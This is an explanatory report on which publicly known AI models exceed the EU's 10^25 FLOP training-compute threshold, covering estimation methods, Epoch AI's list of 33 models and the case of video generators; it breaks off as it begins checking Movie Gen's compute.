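# What kinds of AI models exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute

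## Training compute, public databases and what counts as over-inclusion

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which the law firm Cravath (2026) describes as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models are subject to extra duties, and the European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Critics object that such thresholds include models too specialised or too weak to do the harm that lawmakers had in mind. Whether they are right depends partly on which publicly known models exceed 10^25 FLOP and what those models do.

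A FLOP total measures total work, not speed, though chip makers quote speeds in similar-looking units. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25, so training runs of this size use thousands of chips at once.

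### Why lawmakers count operations

A regulator would ideally sort models by how dangerous they are, but nobody can measure that directly, especially before a model exists. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts because they have to plan and pay for it, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler point out that the measure is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a less capable model, other things being equal. They estimate that the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million, at rental prices they admit are optimistic, so a threshold at that level mostly excludes small firms and universities. Cravath adds a legal argument for some kind of numerical threshold, which is that a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers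 unsure whether the rules apply to them.

More compute tends to reduce a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the combined link between compute and risk is weaker still. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want it used only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, with tests of a model's capabilities determining which safeguards it needs. If compute is used this way, some false positives are acceptable, but their number and the burden each one imposes still matter.

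The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and applies it only to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. California's SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*) use 10^26. A US executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

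### Two ways to estimate training compute

Given a model's size and the amount of data it trained on, the sum is short. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about four more. Hence:

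training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. This formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly the part that relates each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, a difference of only about 6%.

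Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Only these active parameters belong in the formula for training compute, and counting every parameter can wrongly put a model above the threshold. For example, a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold. Using the total parameter count would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

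The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the main public database of AI models, which is kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, uses 989 trillion operations per second as the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a successor to the A100. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s therefore perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. They need 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%.

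Each method can serve as a check on the other. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take that many chips about 68 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for a leading model. They also compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers disclosed enough for both calculations, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, but it could put a model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on either side of the European one.

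Epoch AI prefers to count operations from parameters and data when it can, because an outsider using the hardware method usually has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, since it works for any training technique and lets developers keep their designs private. The Commission accepts either method as long as the provider's estimate is accurate to within 30%, which outsiders' estimates seldom are.

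Often they can use neither method, because the developer has published no parameter count, dataset size or hardware details. Epoch AI then sometimes infers compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its score. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose true figures it had, the imputed estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The error put Qwen-2.5 72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, above the threshold, with an imputed figure of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24.

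Sources also disagree about what belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They argue that the evidence linking compute to capability comes from that phase, and that later fine-tuning usually adds only around 1%. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate models that only assist. In 2024 the choice hardly affected which models exceeded the threshold, but it matters more as developers use more compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, used about a fifth of its training compute after pre-training.

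### Epoch AI's database of models

No government publishes a register of models with their training compute, so outside counts rely heavily on Epoch AI's database. It covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets a low bar for entry, requiring reliable documentation that the model exists and matters to machine learning, a component that learns, and an actual training run, not just a design. Staff find candidates in literature reviews, conference papers, leaderboards, company announcements and the news, and an automated web search adds new releases each week. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) also describes searches in 15 languages other than English, which found many Chinese models that English-language coverage had missed.

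Epoch AI's *Records* shows a compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%. Many of the models without one are small academic models that are irrelevant here, but some are major commercial models.

Within the database, Epoch AI marks out overlapping subsets:

- *Notable* models are those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, have over a million monthly users, cost a great deal to train or made history in some other way.
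- *Frontier* models were in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. (*Records* has top 5 instead.)
- *Large-scale* models used more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU threshold.

The cost criterion for notable models is helpful here because a public model above 10^25 FLOP should usually meet it, even if the model only folds proteins or generates videos. The threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is higher. The frontier label is less helpful than it sounds because it is permanent, so a model that ranked third in 2023 keeps it even if it has since fallen far behind.

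Each entry also carries one or more domain labels, such as language, vision or biology. Rahman and colleagues sorted the 81 large-scale models known in April 2024 and found that 69 were language models, 5 combined vision and language, and 7 had not been trained on language or text. But their language group included models that write code and models that predict protein sequences, so a language label does not mean that a model is general-purpose. Galactica, which was trained for both ordinary language and biology, has both labels. The group of models without confirmed compute had a higher share of image, video and robotics models. Epoch AI says that its coverage is best for language and vision and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation.

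The gaps in public databases fall more heavily on the narrow models that critics of compute thresholds worry about, so a low count of narrow models is weaker evidence than a low count of chatbots would be. Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may train large models without announcing them, and could not say how many.

Epoch AI labels each compute figure it has as Confident (within a factor of 3 of the true value), Likely (within a factor of 10) or Speculative (within a factor of 30). It intends these ranges as 90% intervals, so about one in ten true values should fall outside the stated range.

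| Label | Range around an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Smallest estimate whose whole range is above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 6.7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

An estimate of twice the threshold therefore does not establish that a model exceeds it, even with the best label, Confident. The labels can overstate the uncertainty about compute, however, because each one describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size). Confident also covers everything from a threefold uncertainty to a figure published by the developer.

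### Domain and distance from the largest training run

Models above the threshold can be classified by what they do, such as chatbots, video generators and biology models, and separately by how large their training runs were compared with the largest at the time. A chart that listed "older and smaller models" as another type would mix these two classifications, because a chatbot or video generator can also have a training run far below the largest.

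This report therefore sorts models along two axes. One is domain. A general language model works mainly through text and handles many kinds of task, though it may also take in or produce images and sound. A narrow model serves one field or produces one kind of output, such as protein sequences, driving decisions or video. This differs slightly from Epoch AI's labels, which can place a chatbot that reads photographs under both language and vision, whereas this report classes it only as general.

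By scale, a model is below-frontier if its training used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run at a stated date. Epoch AI uses the same 10% cut-off in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) to decide which models are near the largest run. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models trained with between 10^25 FLOP (the EU threshold) and about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 405B, are therefore above the threshold but below-frontier. If a developer has trained a larger model than Grok 4 without publicising it, which is quite possible, the cut-off should be higher and the range wider.

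The date matters because the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as the range of models at the frontier. That range included OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 is as general as it was then, but its training compute is now about 4% of the largest known run's.

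Developers often train a base model from scratch and then train it further to make several derivatives. Epoch AI's projections count each such family once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from it, are a single entry. Counting every derivative would inflate the total without adding any new large training runs.

### Three meanings of over-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers models that do not pose the risk it was written for. People who call compute thresholds over-inclusive can mean quite different things.

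Some people call a threshold over-inclusive when it covers a narrow model. A video generator, for example, might take 10^25 FLOP to train and still be unable to help anyone write malicious software. This concern has a good technical basis, because the research linking compute to capability is mostly about general models. Heim and Koessler warn that a compute threshold makes sense in a specialised field only if compute tracks risk in that field, and they found the evidence thin for biological models. But a narrow model can still be dangerous. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because its drafters thought a small specialised model could be dangerous in its own way.

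Others mean that the model is weak, usually because it is old or small by current standards. Erben and colleagues say that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they suggest raising it to 10^26. The measure of weakness used here is whether a model is below the frontier. This measure is imperfect because training methods improve, so a model trained today on 2 × 10^25 FLOP should be more capable than GPT-4, which used about the same amount. A below-frontier model is therefore a candidate for over-inclusion, and confirming that it is over-included requires evidence about its abilities.

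A capable model may also be *contained*, for instance because its developer runs it only in-house or sells access only to vetted customers. Such a model arguably needs less oversight than one that anybody can download, but that depends on how the developer controls access and how well it guards the model against theft, neither of which can be inferred from the model's domain or training compute. The counts that follow cover narrow models and weak ones, but not contained ones.

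## The 33 models that Epoch AI listed in June 2025

The main public count of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a list of 33 that Epoch AI drew up in June 2025. Thirty are language models. The other three are narrow models that generate video: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI also looked for image, audio, biology and game-playing models at that scale and found none.

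### How the search worked

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes thousands of chips, so Epoch AI began its search with companies that had them. It reviewed all recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked the other developers in its database more briefly, along with the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models.

Epoch AI used test scores to find large models from less familiar developers. It started with three models that it already placed at or above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Inflection-2 from the American start-up Inflection AI. Any model that matched or beat the lowest of their three scores on a given test became a candidate. The tests included MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and the search also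 covered two general rankings, Chatbot Arena and HELM. Epoch AI set a lower cutoff for Chinese models, considering every model that scored higher on the rankings CompassRank and CompassArena than models just short of the threshold, such as Yi Lightning and Meta's Llama-3 70B. It then looked more closely at the candidates, since an efficient developer can reach a good score with less compute.

This method would probably find a strong language model from an obscure company, but it could easily miss a weak one. Suppose a company outside the seven used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly trained chatbot that scored below all three reference models and that few people downloaded. The search would have missed it. Yet such a chatbot would be a clear case of the over-inclusion that critics worry about, because lawmakers had capable models in mind and the threshold would cover one that could do very little.

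Narrow models were harder to search for systematically. Video and image generators have no standard tests that most developers report, so Epoch AI examined the leading services one at a time and judged them by users' preferences and how much hardware the developer had. For audio, biology and game-playing, Epoch AI says it searched and found no models above 10^25 FLOP, but it doesn't describe any tests or cut-offs.

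An earlier search covered those fields. When Rahman and colleagues looked for models above 10^23 FLOP in early 2024, they used Papers With Code, a site that collected papers and results from every branch of machine learning. They examined the top model on each benchmark with more than 100 submissions, and every model on the site with at least a billion parameters. They would probably not have missed a published protein model or game player trained with 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times their cut-off.

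Sellers of commercial products often keep the technical details secret. Rahman and colleagues give the cybersecurity products of Darktrace and McAfee as typical examples. Sometimes it is unclear whether a company has trained a large model at all. Einstein GPT, for instance, might run on Salesforce's own model or on one from OpenAI.

### What each estimate rests on

The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. Meta, xAI, Inflection AI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (maker of the GLM models) have two each. ByteDance (Doubao-pro), Huawei (Pangu Ultra), Nvidia (Nemotron-4) and the Saudi oil company Aramco (Metabrain) have one each. The tally of 30 general language models includes Metabrain, although its industrial purpose makes that debatable.

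Epoch AI labels each estimate high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The table groups the models by this label and by the kind of evidence behind each estimate.

| Label | Main evidence | Models (estimate in units of 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision (9) | Developer's published total | Inflection-2 (1.0) |
| | Parameters and training data | Pangu Ultra (1.1), GLM-4 (1.2), Nemotron-4 340B (1.8), Doubao-pro (2.5), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2) |
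| | Hardware, training time and company statements | Grok-2 (3.0), Grok-3 (46) |
| Low-precision (14) | Parameters and training data | Aramco Metabrain AI (1.1) |
| | Hardware and training time | GPT-4 (2.1) |
| | Statements about cost or relative compute | Inflection-2.5 (1.0), Mistral Large (1.1), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4) |
| | Test scores | Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), GLM-4-Plus (3.6), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4) |
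| | Test scores combined with hardware details | Mistral Large 2 (2.1), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0) |
| Speculative (10) | Comparison with earlier Claude models | Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Claude Opus 4 (15) |
| | Comparison with other models, and the developer's resources | No figure: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 |

Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and all 25 are language models. Of the other eight, four are from OpenAI and four are from Google. These eight include all three video generators, which Epoch AI listed because they outperformed a Meta video model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Counting only models with numerical estimates would therefore leave no media-generation models above the threshold. The estimates are missing because the developers disclose so little, so their absence is poor evidence that the video generators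 are smaller than the language models.

Some of the compute estimates are also less certain than they appear. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, and it assumed that the developer had used at least as much compute for the newer model. Inflection-2.5 is on the list only because of this assumption, which is reasonable but could be wrong, since developers sometimes get better results from less compute.

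The estimate for Claude Opus 4 depends on a longer chain of inference. The researchers thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up successor. Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4, so they put it between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each step is uncertain, and the estimate could be far off. But the bottom of the range is five times the threshold, so Opus 4 is more likely to belong on the list than Inflection-2.5, even though its label is worse.

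The high-precision estimates are also uncertain. If "high-precision" allows the same factor of three as the label Confident in the main database, only four of the nine models would still reach 10^25 FLOP if their compute had been overestimated by that much: Grok-2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3. Grok-2 would only just reach it, and Behemoth's figure was provisional because the model was still in training when the list came out. A factor of three is too pessimistic for a model such as Llama 3.1, whose developer has published its size and the amount of training data, but it may be about right for others. Inflection-2, Pangu Ultra and GLM-4 are all within 20% of the threshold, so even a small error in the token count could put them below it.

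### Imputing compute from test scores

Seven of the 25 figures come from test scores alone, and two more come partly from them. For each test, such as MMLU or GPQA, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve through the models whose compute is known. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off as models approach full marks. When a model's compute is unknown, Epoch AI reads an estimate off each curve and takes the median, which keeps one odd test from distorting the result.

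The simplest curve of this shape, with the score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

where C is training compute, m sets the compute at which a model gets half the answers right, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The second formula shows that the method is fragile at high scores. With invented values of m = 24.5 and k = 1.5, a rise in score from 50% to 55% increases the compute estimate by about a third, from 3.2 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A rise from 85% to 90% roughly doubles it, from 4.5 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The best models usually score near the top of older tests, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can change their estimates a great deal.

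Training methods also improve over time. A 2024 model needs less compute than a 2022 model to reach the same score, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family. This correction works for models from about the same period. Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because it didn't trust the method for that model, which came out later than the others. It said the model's true compute would probably be lower than its scores suggested.

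To test how well imputation works, the researchers removed a model with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared the estimate with the known value. They then removed all three Llama-3 models at once, which is a stricter test because models from the same family are similar and can improve each other's estimates.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
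|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Whole Llama-3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Whole Llama-3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
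| Whole Llama-3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error of 2.2 times has a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The direction of the errors matters as much as their size when counting models above a threshold. Five of the seven estimates were too high. The true figure was below 10^25 in five of the tests, but the imputed figure was above it in two of those (Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama-3 model). The other two tests were of Llama-3 405B, whose true figure is above the threshold, and neither estimate fell below it. Seven tests are too few to establish a bias, but these suggest that imputation is more likely to add a model to the list wrongly than to leave one out.

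Twelve of the 25 numerical estimates are no more than 2.2 times the threshold. The factor of 2.2 describes only imputed estimates, so being within it does not make all twelve doubtful. Of the twelve, only the estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo are based entirely on test scores, and the one for Mistral Large 2 is partly based on them. The evidence for the other eight ranges from Nemotron's parameter count and dataset size to the guess about Inflection-2.5.

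If the seven purely imputed figures were 2.2 times the true values, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below the threshold, GPT-4 Turbo would be exactly on it, and the other four would stay above it. If the figures were 5 times the true values, only GPT-4.5 would stay above it.

In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and said that it had better evidence for these figures than for the model's total FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the low ends of both ranges give about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends about 5.6 × 10^26. The imputed figure of 6.4 × 10^25 is therefore too low by a factor of about two to nine. GPT-4.5 is above the EU's threshold either way, but the higher estimates probably put it above the American threshold of 10^26 as well. In the June 2025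 figures, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 exceeded the American threshold.

The same analysis gives GPT-4o a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true value is below 10^25. The imputed value of 3.8 × 10^25 falls within this range. GPT-4o therefore very probably belongs on the list, but outsiders cannot be certain.

Imputation is too inaccurate to determine whether reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, exceed 10^25 FLOP. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and their scores depend partly on that extra work. Their training is also different. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new techniques that appeared around September 2024 made the phase after pre-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance.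 A curve fitted to ordinary models could therefore overestimate a reasoning model's compute by a factor of about ten, though this rough figure varies from test to test.

Epoch AI used a simpler argument for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was probably built on a base at least as capable as an earlier model on the list (GPT-4o for o1 and o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro for Gemini 2.5 Pro), and OpenAI and Google had plenty of hardware. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the earlier estimates, which are uncertain. If Gemini 1.5 Pro's imputed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is too high, the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker.

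### The 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out

Besides the 33, Epoch AI identified 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently exclude. Some had estimates below the threshold with margins of error that extended above it. Others had too little public information for an estimate, but they ranked well enough on a leaderboard, and their developers had enough hardware, that they might have exceeded the threshold.

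If all 22 were above the threshold, the total would be 55. That is an upper limit for the models the researchers had noticed, and it is unlikely because they thought each of the 22 was more likely below the threshold than above it. The total would be lower if any of the 33 listed models were actually below the threshold. Excluding the ten speculative entries leaves 23 models, all of them language models. Counting only the high-precision entries leaves nine.

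The group of 22 includes at least two video generators, Kling and Seedance, both from Chinese companies. If both were above the threshold, the number of video generators would rise from three to five. Among the models that the researchers examined by name, the true number of video generators above the threshold could be anywhere from zero to five. The count of language models could be off by more, but they would still be the great majority after any plausible correction.

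### Base models and releases

The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI did not separately count releases built on a model already above the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is a single entry, although other developers have fine-tuned it into many variants. This was partly because Epoch AI expected that the EU would not regulate most fine-tuned versions unless the changes significantly altered the model's risk.

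The list does not follow this rule consistently. It has separate entries for o1 and o3, although the researchers thought that OpenAI had probably built both on an existing frontier model. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI presumed that the base was GPT-4o, or GPT-4o mini for the smaller versions, and estimated that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. For GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be between 3.8 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Unless the extra training was at the very top of that range, o1 and o3 exceed the threshold only because their totals include GPT-4o's compute.

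A count of base models would exclude both, leaving 28 language models and three video models, or 31 in total. If every release counts, both stay in and the many updates and variants that the list omits are added, which could make the total much larger. Epoch AI acknowledges, in its projections of future model counts, that a law might treat each variant as a separate model.

Base models are the better unit for judging over-inclusion, because a rule that covers ten variants of one chatbot still covers only one kind of system. Such a rule may create a lot of paperwork, though, and a developer who has to file documents for each variant may reasonably disagree with counting only base models.

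### The same comparison at 10^23 FLOP

With only 33 models, one or two mistakes can noticeably change the proportions. Many more models exceed 10^23 FLOP, and looking at them shows whether language dominates only among the very largest training runs.

By the same definition, the share of language models barely changed between April and October 2024, while the total number of models counted nearly tripled. Rahman and colleagues counted 69 language models among 81 models in April, or 85%. *Large-Scale AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) counted 198 among 221 in October, or 90%, but it included 30 models that handle both language and images. The April count listed five such models separately, and including them raises its share to 74 of 81, or 91%.

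Part of that growth may come from a looser rule for what to include. Epoch AI describes the 221 models in the October count as having known compute, but the same page reports 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and another 94 that probably do, which add up to 221. The October count therefore seems to include unconfirmed models, whereas the 81 models in the April count were all confirmed. Including them makes it less certain that every model counted exceeds the threshold, but it gives a better picture of the models' domains, because image and video companies are among those least likely to publish training details. Even with the unconfirmed models included, nine in ten worked with language.

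Above 10^25 FLOP, the share in June 2025 was 30 of 33, which is again 91%. The close match is partly luck, given the small numbers, but it suggests that narrow models make up roughly the same minority share at both levels. The narrow models above 10^23 FLOP include image generators, video generators, models of biological sequences and robotics models, while the three above 10^25 FLOP are all video generators.

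The language label also covers some code and protein models, but this hardly matters at 10^25 FLOP because nearly every name on the list belongs to a chatbot or the model behind one.

Language models did not always dominate. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP, in 2017, were both game players from DeepMind, and Rahman and colleagues found no other model on that scale until a Google chatbot in 2020. So for about three years, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered only narrow models. How over-inclusive a threshold is depends on what developers use compute for, which has changed before.

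### The count in December 2026

The June 2025 list is now a year and a half old. Epoch AI last updated the database behind it in the second half of November 2026. A copy that the data-hosting site DataHub last updated in March 2026 still has separate fields for models with an estimate above 10^25 FLOP (like the 33) and models that may be above it (like the 22). But none of the ten short analyses in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from 18 September to 3 December 2026 gives a new total.

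The latest total on Epoch AI's own pages is in a September 2025 version of *Data on AI Models*. *Data on AI Models* lists "over 30" models as of June 2025, which agrees with the list of 33. It also reports that developers announced about two models above the threshold each month during 2024. At that pace, about 36 more would have appeared between June 2025 and December 2026, bringing the total close to 70. This is only an extrapolation, and it doesn't show how many of the new models would be narrow.

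Two later models can be added with more confidence. One is xAI's Grok 4, whose training run is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI roughly estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on 246 million hours of H100 time, a figure it derived from what it knew of Grok-3 and from xAI's often vague public statements. At 30–50% utilisation, those hours would yield 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26, xAI would have needed about 57% utilisation, or would have needed to do part of the work in a faster, less precise number format. Even the lowest of these figures is 26 times the threshold.

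The other is OpenAI's GPT-5, with a median estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the threshold, a comfortable margin but a much smaller one than Grok 4's. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and it focused on extra training on a smaller base model.

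Adding both models brings the list to 35, of which 32 are language models and three are video generators. The number with a numerical estimate rises to 27, none of them a video generator. The additions may represent fewer than two new base models. The estimates for Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) are so close that xAI could have built Grok 4 on Grok-3, and GPT-5 might likewise be a further-trained version of an earlier OpenAI model. Neither company has disclosed enough to settle this.

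The total of 35 is therefore a minimum based on published estimates, and the true number is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a training run on this scale cost tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A large developer could now train a video, audio or biology model with 10^25 FLOP for a tiny part of its budget. So although most narrow fields had no model on the mid-2025 list, this is only limited evidence that they still had none at the end of 2026.

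Many newer models have no comparable published figure. In its analyses from autumn 2026, Epoch AI discusses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 but gives no training compute for either. In 2025 it forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Informal guesses put some 2026 training runs above 10^27 FLOP. If they are right, Grok 4 is no longer the model with the most training compute, but they are too imprecise to use in a count. On the original list, GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 had no point estimate when the list was published.

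New estimates have also become harder to make. Imputation supplied or supported nine of the 25 original figures, but it does not work for reasoning models, which now include most of the leading systems. The definition of training compute has become less clear too. For example, Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. The answer could determine whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. DataHub's copy of the database has separate fields for compute used after pre-training and compute used to generate synthetic data, so a future count could show how many models exceed the threshold under each definition.

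## Video and image generators

OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 are the only narrow models on Epoch AI's list, so they are the main evidence for any claim that the EU threshold already covers narrow models. Neither company has published enough detail for a direct estimate of training compute, so Epoch AI compared the three models with Movie Gen, a video generator about which Meta published much more.

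### The comparison with Movie Gen

Epoch AI estimates that Movie Gen's training compute was slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It says that Sora and Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in preference tests and rankings, and better models have usually used more training compute. OpenAI and Google, which developed Sora and Veo 2, also had plenty of hardware. If the two models used more compute than Movie Gen, they probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to Veo 3, Google's later model.

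In a preference test, people watch two clips made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Ranking sites turn thousands of these votes into ratings, usually on the Elo scale, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

The evidence that viewers prefer Veo 2 to Movie Gen is fairly good, though it comes from Google. Fortune (2024) reported that in Google's own tests, 59% of raters preferred Veo 2 to OpenAI's newly released Sora Turbo, while 27% preferred Sora Turbo. Google said Veo 2 beat Movie Gen by a similar margin.

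The evidence for Sora is weaker. *Movie Gen* (Meta, 2024) reports the opposite result from Meta's own test, in which Movie Gen's share of wins against Sora was 8 percentage points higher than its share of losses, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Meta had no access to Sora, so it used clips that OpenAI had posted online, which were probably OpenAI's best. To compensate, Meta picked one of five Movie Gen clips for each prompt. The lead could be chance, and Meta had an interest in the result, but the test offers little evidence that viewers preferred Sora.

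Ratings also don't explain why Sora is on the list and Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is not. CGWORLD (2025) reported a February 2025 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that had Veo 2 first, Kling 1.5 Pro second and Sora third. Even in Google's own tests, slightly under half of raters chose Veo 2 over Kling 1.5. So Epoch AI must be distinguishing Sora from Kling mainly by hardware. OpenAI certainly had enough chips to train a 10^25 FLOP video model, but it also had language models to train on them, and having enough chips for a training run is weak evidence that a company did one.

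### Movie Gen's compute, worked out from its paper

Meta's paper gives enough detail to check the figure that the whole comparison starts from.

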